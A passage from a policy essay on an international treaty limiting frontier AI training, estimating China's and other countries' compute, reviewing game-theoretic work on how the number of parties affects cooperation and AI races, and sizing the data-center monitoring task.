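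Other evidence on smuggling suggests both lower and higher totals. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a gap of more than $3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian trade records that is consistent with smuggling. At $36,000 per H100e, that is only about 90,000 H100e. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about a million H100e at an H100's power draw, and could be 1.8 million with newer chips. Their figure is from December 2026, so another year of smuggling may explain some of the difference from Epoch AI's median.

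### Rented chips and the total

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower bound adds up rentals that journalists and others have reported. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million. Removing what American frontier labs use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers leaves 9 million.

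The upper bound of 9 million is everything that cloud companies could rent to anyone. It isn't a serious estimate of Chinese use, because China would have to be their only customer. King thinks the truth is probably near the lower end. The post also suggests that renting may raise China's compute by more than 60%, but this implies a starting point of about 1.1 million H100e, which excludes smuggled chips. If they are included, renting 670,000 H100e adds about 36%.

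ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles from 2026, attempts the full total. The first article adds up four sources of supply:

| Source of compute (million H100e) | ChinaTalk, with 90% interval | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 0.46 (0.40–0.57) | About 1.2 with the next row (implied by Epoch AI) |
| Made in China | 0.90 (0.56–1.10) | |
| Smuggled | 0.45 (0.19–1.35) | 0.66 (0.29–1.6) (Epoch AI) |
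| Rented abroad | 1.03 (0.6–1.8) | At least 0.67 (King) |
| Total | 2.8 (1.8–4.8) | About 2.5 |

The two smuggling estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI thinks a larger share of the chips were recent. It estimates about 25% more chips than ChinaTalk but nearly 50% more compute. Both estimates draw on an earlier one from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

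ChinaTalk's second article works backward from demand. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so at 55% utilization this takes 431,000 installed. Training adds 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. The article then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any given moment, since many are in transit, newly installed or in reserve:

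558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

With 10% instead of 20% the answer is 5.6 million, and with 30% it is 1.9 million.

The two articles arrived at the same figure, 2.8 million, though their authors didn't share numbers until both had finished. ChinaTalk takes the match as a sign that the figure may be about right, but I think relying on it would be risky.

The last step appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or training runs. At a given moment, about 237,000 chips are serving users and about 34,000 are training, if the article's 298 million chip-hours of training are spread evenly over a year. Dividing the sum by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, with a range from 0.9 to 2.7 million.

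The two methods also measure different things. The supply total includes about a million H100e outside China. The demand total estimates how much compute Chinese users and developers need, wherever the chips are, and adds a guess at how many more chips are unused. The supply estimate is better because about half of it is based on sales and production records.

The rented part of China's compute may now shrink. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, describes a new Commerce Department rule that closes the loophole through which Chinese developers rented American chips in overseas data centers. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to licenses for Nvidia's H200, would raise the 2027 ratio of US to Chinese compute from 6 to 12. This roughly fits ChinaTalk's breakdown, in which rented and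 smuggled chips make up 52% of China's total.

China's legal stock could also jump. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so one decision by Beijing could add almost as much compute as Epoch AI estimates has been smuggled in total. A territorial rule would have to specify whether chips in a Hong Kong warehouse already count as China's.

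The 1.9 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025 could in theory support nearly 60 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, but the chips are scattered among many companies. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now ranks as the world's largest. If Colossus 2 has between 700,000 and 1.4 million H100e, Horinger has 49,000 to 98,000. That is enough for a 10^26 FLOP run if the chips work well together, but according to Blablová and Rahman, as of mid-2025 Huawei had disclosed training runs on only several thousand of its own chips.

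Rented clusters may be more useful for training than their share suggests. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented clusters for large runs, because of the delay in long-distance communication, but a run can take place entirely inside one overseas data center. Treaty inspections limited to Chinese territory would miss such runs.

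### The next tier

No other country has nearly as much compute as China, but a 10^26 FLOP training run needs much less than China has. The 32,000 H100s needed to finish such a run in 90 days draw about 46 megawatts, at 1,450 watts per chip. A one-gigawatt site could power about 20 such runs at once.

France is the only country in this group with a developer clearly above 10^25 FLOP. Mistral could probably reach 10^26 by renting compute, without a national project. But Europe as a whole has little compute of its own. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* cites 123,000 H100e in operation in Europe at the start of 2026, against 1.4 million in the US. Both numbers must be too low, since OpenAI alone used more than 1.4 million, but the ratio is informative. The Carnegie Endowment found that Europe's major reported AI data centers together seemed to have less computing power than the cluster Amazon built for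 Anthropic.

Saudi Arabia has the clearest state-funded route to 10^26 FLOP. HUMAIN, a company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, has eleven data centers of 200 megawatts each under construction, according to theCUBE Research. Each could hold about 138,000 H100s, enough for four runs of 10^26 FLOP. HUMAIN plans to build its own models, but it also has an agreement with xAI, so some of the capacity may go to foreign developers.

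The United Arab Emirates has announced 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, tied with India for the most on Europe 2031's list of large projects outside the US, China and Europe. None of its Falcon models is among the 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The country could become a developer itself or mainly a host for other countries' developers, depending on who gets the chips. The Carnegie Endowment describes the Gulf states as offering energy and capital to attract developers, which suggests the Emirates will mainly be a host.

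India has announced 5 gigawatts of capacity and South Korea 4, and neither country has a developer on the list. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already run cloud data centers in India. The announced sites would be large enough for many runs of 10^26 FLOP, but they may not be built, and domestic developers may not have first use of them.

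Japan and the UK are harder to classify. Japan has domestic and foreign cloud companies, and at least one domestic company can supply enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run, but a Chinese customer has reserved them. The UK has research clusters, commercial data centers and Google DeepMind's staff. On the public evidence, both countries matter more as places where others train models or do research than as independent developers.

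All these countries buy their best chips from American companies. The United States could therefore slow most of the next tier by withholding export licenses, without a treaty. The new Commerce rule already requires additional licenses for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia.

### States that matter because of what they supply

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have no developers on the list, but their companies control steps that almost every advanced AI chip depends on. Taiwan's TSMC runs the factories, the Netherlands' ASML makes the lithography machines, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make the high-bandwidth memory. Japanese companies supply materials and equipment. According to an unsigned web chart, *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, they account for 55% of silicon wafers and 70% of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking,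 though the exact shares are uncertain.

A treaty could count new AI chips in Taiwan, where companies package nearly all the advanced ones. Because packaging is so concentrated, Epoch AI can estimate national shares from customs records. If an outside group can do this with public data, a government with access to the factories could keep a much more exact register, at least of the chips that pass through Taiwan.

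Suppliers can also hold back a country that refuses to join a treaty. Without the best foreign equipment, China's main chipmaker, SMIC, had a reported yield (the share of chips that work) of below 50% for its advanced chips in 2025, compared with about 90% at TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to a shock in chip supply.

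The four countries' leverage would take effect at different speeds. If Taiwan or South Korea stopped deliveries, chip production would suffer within months. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, factories could keep using the ones they have, so the effect would build up over years. A supplier outside the treaty, however, could sell to a country that was breaking the limits.

These governments don't have complete control over their companies' products, though. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million chip dies that went to Huawei, even though American controls should have prevented it. The US also restricts what TSMC may make for Chinese customers, so Taiwan's government doesn't decide alone. According to Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026), Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these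 activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its companies hold one position. Hosting a company's headquarters or its factory therefore isn't enough to show that a government is in control.

Supplier states have much less power over chips that are already installed. Taiwan could tell a treaty body how many chips TSMC made and who bought them, but it couldn't switch any of them off. But global AI compute capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so it doubles about every seven months. At that pace, control over new chips would still greatly help an agreement signed soon.

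## Whether fewer parties make an agreement easier to reach

The claim that fewer actors make bargaining easier is mostly about states, and by most ways of counting only a handful of states have enough compute to matter. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have studied how a group's size affects its members' ability to cooperate, usually on arms, trade or pollution. Most conclude that larger groups cooperate less well, but several of their reasons apply only partly to AI.

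### Why larger groups cooperate less

The economist Mancur Olson made the best-known argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It concerns public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped to pay for them. Suppose a measure costs the country that takes it 10 and produces benefits worth 60, which all countries share equally. In a group of four, the country's own share is 15, so it gains even if it acts alone. In a group of twenty, its share is 3, so it does better to free-ride, leaving the cost to others. If all twenty reason this way, no country acts, although each would gain 50 if they all did.

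In a passage that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes, Olson expected self-interested people to serve their common interest only if the group was "quite small" or if coercion or "some other special device" made them do so. Coercion is a real possibility with AI because a few states control the supply of chips.

Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that when more states are involved, it is harder to find out what each one wants and to settle on terms. In 1914 many governments had to understand each other and failed, whereas in the Cuban missile crisis only two had to. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, can't control its own agencies or can't tell whether others are cheating.

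Oye's last reason is that a larger group finds it harder to punish a defector without hurting everyone else. Two prisoners who expect to meet again can keep each other silent by threatening to answer a confession with a confession. With twenty prisoners, one confession may convict them all. If the other nineteen retaliate by confessing next time, they hurt each other as well as the culprit, and the retaliation can spread until nobody cooperates. In the concluding essay of the same 1985 symposium, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane write that for reciprocity to work, the players must be able to identify the defector, aim their retaliation at it and have enough reason to retaliate.

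If parties to an AI treaty could respond to a breach only by resuming training, they would also punish those that had complied. For example, if France exceeded a cap and the US restarted its own large training runs in response, this would hurt China and everyone else who had kept to the terms. Cutting off France's chip supply would target France more precisely.

States can also shrink the group, but Oye warns that a smaller group usually gains less from cooperating and that outsiders may undermine its arrangements if they suffer enough from them.

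### How many countries a treaty can hold

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* uses hockey helmets to introduce choices whose payoff depends on how many other people make the same one. After a stick fractured the skull of the Boston player Teddy Green in 1969, most professionals still went without helmets, some out of vanity and many because they believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. For such choices, Schelling asked how small a group could be and still gain by cooperating when nobody outside it did.

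Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, works out that number for treaties. Each of N identical countries either cooperates or doesn't. When z of them cooperate, the payoffs are:

cooperator: −c + dz  
non-cooperator: bz

Here c is the cost of cooperating, and each cooperating country adds d to the payoff of every cooperator and b to the payoff of every non-cooperator. A group of k countries gains by cooperating, even if no other country does, when −c + dk is above zero, so k must exceed c/d.

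With five countries, c = 4 and b = d = 3, two countries are enough for a treaty to benefit its members, since each gets −4 + 6 = 2. The three outsiders get 6 each without cooperating. A third country would get only 5 if it joined, so it stays out. Neither member leaves, because the other would then stop cooperating too and both would get nothing. The treaty therefore stays at two members, and the five countries get a total of 22. If all five cooperated, they would get 11 each, or 55 in total.

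The five could try to do better by threatening to punish anyone who cheats. In the version of the model where countries meet repeatedly, the others stop cooperating until the cheat has made amends by cooperating alone for a while. During that time each punisher gets b, which is 3. If they forgave the cheat at once, they would go back to 11. They would therefore forgive, every country knows it, and so the threat doesn't deter anyone. Punishment is believable only if b is at least −c + dN, which gives a maximum size for a treaty that everyone joins:

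N ≤ (b + c)/d

With these numbers the limit is two countries. With b = d = 1 and c = 149 it rises to 150, but each country then gives up 149 to receive 150, a net gain of 1. In general, Barrett finds that full cooperation among many countries holds only when they have little to gain from it. He had reached much the same view from two earlier models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994), which found that treaties can do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share a resource.

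Later work suggests somewhat better prospects for large agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that if members cooperate only in part, membership can be large and can grow from a small start. However, states must then choose between a deep, lasting treaty with few members and a shallow, short-lived one with many. By this reasoning, an AI agreement that only required states to report large training runs might attract many members, while a ban on such runs would attract few.

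These results assume that countries are identical, which Barrett says they "most certainly are not", and how far they apply to AI depends on that assumption. Most of the world's 190 or so states have no developer that could carry out a frontier run, so they give up little by signing and the treaty loses little if they don't. Three or four states have a developer that has passed 10^25 FLOP, and perhaps ten could host one within a few years. The model's pessimistic results for three countries are therefore relevant to AI, while those for 200 mostly aren't. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, sees a huge qualitative difference between games with two players and games with three, because two players can always sustain full cooperation in his models and three sometimes can't.

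In these models, nobody can be excluded from the benefits, either. That is true of a cleaner atmosphere, but a treaty could reserve advanced chips for its members.

### When one violator is enough

A pollution treaty still does some good if one member cheats, but a treaty against building a dangerous AI system might not if a single system could cause the catastrophe. In that case, the treaty's success depends on every party complying. If each party independently complies with probability 0.95, the chance that all n comply is 0.95^n, which is about 0.90 for two parties, 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for twenty.

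Governments watch each other and react to the same events, so it is a poor assumption that they decide independently whether to comply. Suppose relations are calm 80% of the time, when each party complies with probability 0.99, and tense 20% of the time, when each complies with probability 0.79. Each party's average probability of complying is still 0.95, but the chance that all comply falls more slowly as parties join than it would if their decisions were independent. It falls more slowly still if only two parties pose a real risk and each of the others complies with probability 0.999.

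| Parties | Independent, 0.95 each | Same average, shared tension | Two at 0.95, the rest at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

The last column is probably the most realistic for an AI treaty signed today, because few states could breach the treaty even if they wanted to. The column becomes less realistic as more states acquire enough chips to do so. When states' behavior is linked, the first breach may also lead others to follow, and these probabilities leave out that risk.

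A party's own willingness to comply may depend on the same calculation. In the prisoners' dilemma, the standard model in this literature, each side does best by cheating while the other complies. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) is different. The race could start a war between great powers, the winner could lose control of the system, and a system that stayed under control could concentrate enough power to end liberal democracy at home. A rational government would therefore prefer that nobody race, and would race only if it expected others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

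A simple example shows how the number of parties affects a government's choice. Suppose a government values general restraint at 4, racing while the others hold back at 3, a race by everyone at 2, and holding back while someone else races at 1. For simplicity, suppose also that one racer among the others is as bad as many. If q is the chance that all the others hold back, restraint is worth 4q + 1(1 − q) and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above one half. If each of the others independently has a 0.95 chance of holding back, q is 0.95 with two parties and 0.63 with ten. With fifteen, q falls just below one half, so the government will race even though it values general restraint most.

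The number of parties therefore matters even if no government is tempted to free-ride, because it affects what governments believe about each other. Good evidence of compliance could make up for having many members. The argument is weaker if a government thinks it could build superintelligence first and control it. That government may prefer winning to general restraint, which would make the situation a prisoners' dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states know it. A government that believed neither would have little reason to race and not much more reason to sign a treaty.

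### Payments and threats

If each party's compliance is independent of the others', a 0.90 chance that all of them comply requires each to comply with probability 0.99 when there are ten parties and 0.995 when there are twenty. Payments and threats are the usual ways to raise a party's probability of complying.

Barrett doubts that payments do much by themselves. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, compensates developing countries for their costs. In his account, this mostly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their emissions with the problem of getting them to pay poor ones.

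He gives more weight to the protocol's ban on trade in these chemicals with countries outside it. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties signaled that they would restrict its trade, and the threat worked. Sanctions usually hurt those who impose them, so other countries may not believe a threat to use them. They believed this one because without a ban, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty and defeated its purpose.

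AI chips have the same feature. A chip exporter that kept selling to non-members would lose much of what its own restraint had achieved, so its threat to stop selling would be fairly credible, even though stopping would reduce its revenue. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It) goes further and would let only members own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The draft is a model text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

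Under such a rule, a country has more reason to join when more countries already have. Barrett notes that trade sanctions can make each country want to join if enough others have, whatever it thinks of the treaty's aims. Heal and Kunreuther (2004) show in *Interdependent Security* that, for a more general kind of risk, a "minimum critical coalition" can tip everyone else into cooperating. For chips, that coalition might be the US and the states that host the main suppliers: Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. It would have strong leverage over India or the United Arab Emirates, but less over China, which makes a growing share of its own chips.

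### What more teams do to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of competition in AI, which does not include a treaty. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

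A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so teams gain little by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice. The simplest case is one where nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But there is a 1/n chance that it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

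s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. Adding teams reduces safety because a team that probably won't win has little to lose by being reckless, while a small advantage is worth as much to it as it was with fewer teams.

In one of the other two cases, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, every team knows every team's capability. The table gives the probability of disaster at e = 0.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

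| What teams know | μ | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| Nothing | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 5 | 3% | 1% | 17% |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 10% | 22% | 38% |

Adding teams nearly always raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. The risk then falls from 3% to 1% with five teams, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win. With ten teams, the competition is so fierce that even the strongest take some risks, and the risk rises again.

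In this model, knowledge of developers' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, which is a problem for a treaty that depends on disclosure. If inspectors showed every government how far each developer had got and the treaty then collapsed, the race that followed could be worse than one without inspections. This is less of a worry today than in 2013, when Armstrong and colleagues argued that researchers were in effect ignorant of their own capability because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now release their models and publish test scores, so the rows where everyone's capability is known are probably the closest to reality.

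In those rows, how safely the leader behaves depends only on its lead over the second team. A new lab makes the race much more dangerous if it draws level with the leader, but has no effect if it is far behind. The count of all developers above a fixed threshold is therefore the wrong input for the model, and the count of developers whose training runs are close in size to the largest is a better one.

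The model describes what happens without an agreement, so it is only indirectly relevant to bargaining. The worse that outcome is, the more every side gains from an agreement. A growing number of teams could therefore make governments keener on a treaty but also make it harder to arrange. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest merging teams, which is easier within one country than between two.

### Two parties, 190 parties and many companies

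Having few parties doesn't guarantee an easy agreement, because two governments can still each want an advantage over the other. The US and the Soviet Union were the only parties to the START treaty on nuclear arms, yet they needed nine years of intermittent talks to conclude it in 1991. The US left another bilateral treaty with Moscow, on missile defense, in 2002.

Some treaties have many parties. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons and has 191 parties, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193. Both show that many states will sign an ambitious treaty, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires little of most members because they had no realistic prospect of building a bomb. Among states that had one, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left, and all four now have nuclear weapons. If a single breach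 of an AI treaty were enough to cause a catastrophe, a similar record would be a failure.

Under MIRI's model text, each state would prohibit training above the limits by "any entity within its jurisdiction". Companies would be bound through their governments and would not take part in the negotiations. A tenth or fiftieth American developer would not increase the number of parties, so the rising count of developers is almost no guide to how many governments would have to agree.

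The number of companies could still affect the talks through what Oye calls control, a government's ability to make its own side do what it has promised. Control can fail, as it did during the clean-air campaign China began in 2013, when local officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions to protect their industries until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A government can probably keep track of three frontier developers, but it may find it harder to keep its promises if it has thirty, some of them important to a province or state. Other governments know this when they decide how much to trust its commitments.

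### The case for a US-China core

If most of the difficulty comes from the number of governments that must agree on the terms, two of them could write the treaty and the others could join afterwards. MIRI's technical governance team proposes this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. The proposal keeps the council small so that fewer governments would have to consent to change the terms.

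The council in MIRI's model treaty text instead has 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones, and takes most decisions by majority. This gives more states a reason to regard the rules as their own, but the US and China could lose a vote on how to limit their own developers, which neither is likely to accept. The council of two looks easier to negotiate, though less legitimate to other states.

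Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow. The coalition would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would apply sanctions where offers weren't enough. As a last resort, it would disrupt development outside the agreement. The proposal thus relies on Olson's exception for coercion, and the United States and China have more means of coercion in AI than in most fields. They would still need to agree on when to use it, and a state under pressure from Washington could turn to Beijing for help, as states turned to Moscow during the Cold War.

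The argument for including both countries in the core is that neither could gain much time by pausing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-China agreement without global enforcement would gain more time, likely a couple of years, before the next actor caught up. They base these figures on a comparison of model capabilities from the second half of 2025, and add that nobody knows how far the frontier is from superintelligence.

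Training compute gives a rough check on both estimates. Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, from August 2024, took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Google had passed that level with Gemini 1.0 Ultra by December 2023, about eight months earlier. The French company Mistral reached an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP with Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4, which has the same estimate. All four figures are imprecise, but they roughly fit a short lag for China and a longer one for the next country.

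More recent evidence fits less well. No public estimate puts a Chinese or French model above 10^26 FLOP, 22 months after Grok 3 passed that level. Either the gap in compute has grown to well over a year or developers have not disclosed larger runs. Gaps in capability can be smaller than gaps in compute, because followers benefit from better algorithms and from copying the leaders' models.

Given China's hardware, six months seems possible but tight. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs 160,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. Huawei's data center at Horinger would take five to ten months to do the same run if its chips worked well together. Better algorithms since 2025 would shorten the time needed to match Grok 4's capability, but newer American models have probably raised the level China would have to match.

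A pause would also change how fast followers move. If American developers stopped releasing stronger models, Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy, and going past the frontier might take them much longer than reaching it. But idle American chips and unemployed American researchers would be available to anyone allowed to hire them.

The estimate that the next actor would need a couple of years depends heavily on what the two leaders did about chips. Other countries have more than enough chips for a run the size of Grok 4, but American companies operate about half of that compute and supply most of the rest. If the US withheld new chips and ordered its cloud companies not to host such runs, a developer in France or the Gulf could need far more than two years. If the US kept selling chips, the developer might need less than two years, since a state fund could buy the hardware in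 one year and hire people who had already done the work elsewhere. The two governments could delay the others for some time without a global treaty, but they would have to keep enforcing their controls throughout.

### Domestic incentives

Having few parties doesn't help if the two governments don't want an agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist yet. On this view, counting the parties distracts from whether they are willing to agree. The AI Diffusion Framework failed after a change of administration in Washington, without any foreign government having to reject or break it.

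The incentives against restraint are large. The biggest American technology companies have put much of their capital into data centers that would be worth less under a cap on training. Oye observed in 1985 that arms makers and defense planners resist canceling a weapon even in return for a concession from the rival. Cloud companies and their lenders would have similar reasons to resist a cap, and so would any general or minister who expects AI to decide the next war.

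Domestic and international obstacles are partly linked, though. One of the main arguments in Washington against limiting American developers is that China would go ahead regardless. A Chinese commitment that American inspectors could check would remove that argument. Such commitments are easier to get from one rival than from ten, so having fewer parties makes it easier for each government to assure its own public that the others are bound too.

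Olson's theory also implies that having only a few very large developers may make a treaty harder to pass domestically. Companies that each stand to lose tens of billions of dollars can easily organize against it, while the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe are spread over everyone. If hundreds of smaller developers took their place, inspectors would have more to do, but a government that wanted to sign would face less united opposition.

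## Data-center concentration and the work of monitoring

Inspectors' workload would depend less on the number of developers than on the number of sites that hold their chips. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, with a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for their computers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Some of the 99 are still under construction, so nearly half of the world's AI compute is probably in fewer than a hundred sites, all of which anyone can look up.

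### The largest sites

The five largest sites by computing power are all in the United States:

| Site | Owner | Known users | Power for computers (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
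| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Together they have 28% of the power capacity in the database. If they also have 28% of its compute, they hold about 13% of the world's total, or between 8% and 22% given the uncertainty about coverage. At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 alone could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about two days.

In August 2024 the largest site, Google's at Papillion, had computing power equivalent to about 80,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has since doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Errors in the estimates for individual sites could put the true rate between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The world's total AI compute has grown about as fast, so there is no clear sign that the largest site's share of the total is growing.

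Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion should each reach about 3.5 million H100e around the start of 2028. Until then, most new chips will have to go to other sites, so there will be more places to inspect.

### The sites nobody has listed

Epoch AI looks for the largest data centers first and says its coverage is weaker below 100 megawatts, so the unlisted half of the world's AI compute is probably in smaller sites. If the listed sites have as much compute per megawatt as the five largest, they hold about 17 million H100e, which leaves about 20 million elsewhere. Those would fill another 400 sites averaging 50,000 H100e each, or another 2,000 averaging 10,000. Including the listed sites, inspectors would have roughly 500 to 2,100 AI data centers to visit.

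Epoch AI's database of data centers shows what outsiders can find without special access. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported in November 2025 that 13 American sites held about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with 44% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The 13 sites added since then have raised coverage by only two percentage points, partly because the world total was growing and partly because smaller sites each add less.

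An older dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), counted computer clusters instead of buildings. It listed about 500 systems found through news reports, company announcements and lists of supercomputers. When each system started operating, it had at least 1% of the computing power of the leading system at the time. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total in March 2025, and Epoch AI has since retired it in favor of the data-center database.

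The gaps were uneven. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that the older dataset included 43% of Meta's computing power but only 10% of Amazon's, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for China. Meta talks about its clusters much more than Google does. A count from public sources partly measures how much companies disclose, so a treaty that punished disclosure would make such counts worse.

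### Data centers of all kinds

Most data centers don't train AI models. They run websites, banks, email and video streaming, but from outside they can look much like the ones that do. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated how many there were of each size, with 70% intervals:

| Power capacity | Data centers worldwide |
|---|---|
| Above 100 MW | 110–225 |
| Above 10 MW | 335–1,325 |
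| Above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 |

Pilz and Heim added up the sites that big technology companies reported and checked the result against the industry's total electricity use. Companies rarely publish details of data centers they build for themselves, so Pilz and Heim expected to have missed many of these, as well as many Chinese sites.

Pilz and Heim's estimate of the number of sites above 10 megawatts is probably too low for 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated it. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) counts the large data centers run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2024. Synergy's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* puts the number at 1,360 a year later. That is above the top of Pilz and Heim's range, even though these companies have only 48% of the world's data-center capacity. But Synergy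 doesn't use a 10-megawatt cut-off, so some of its sites may be smaller.

*More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) reports that China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023. Pilz and Heim's central estimate for the whole world was only about 540 data centers above 10 megawatts. The Chinese size classes may start below 10 megawatts, but the count supports Pilz and Heim's suspicion that they had missed sites in China. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold 2026) counts 831 data-center construction sites and more than 23 gigawatts under construction at the end of September 2025, about three-quarters of it in the US.

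A monitoring body would have to rule out most of these data centers, but it could do much of that without visiting them. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, so declarations from those five companies would show where most of the chips are.

### Three tasks for a monitoring body

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, divides monitoring into three tasks. A monitoring body must ensure that known chips are used within the rules, track new chips into monitored buildings, and find existing undeclared chips. Having more actors and smaller sites affects these tasks differently.

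At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remain, the operator can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Monitoring is more expensive when more actors are involved, because there are more operators to deal with, and when sites are smaller, because the same number of chips takes more visits. Koopmanschap and Barten still think monitoring is feasible under any cap, because inspectors monitor every chip individually.

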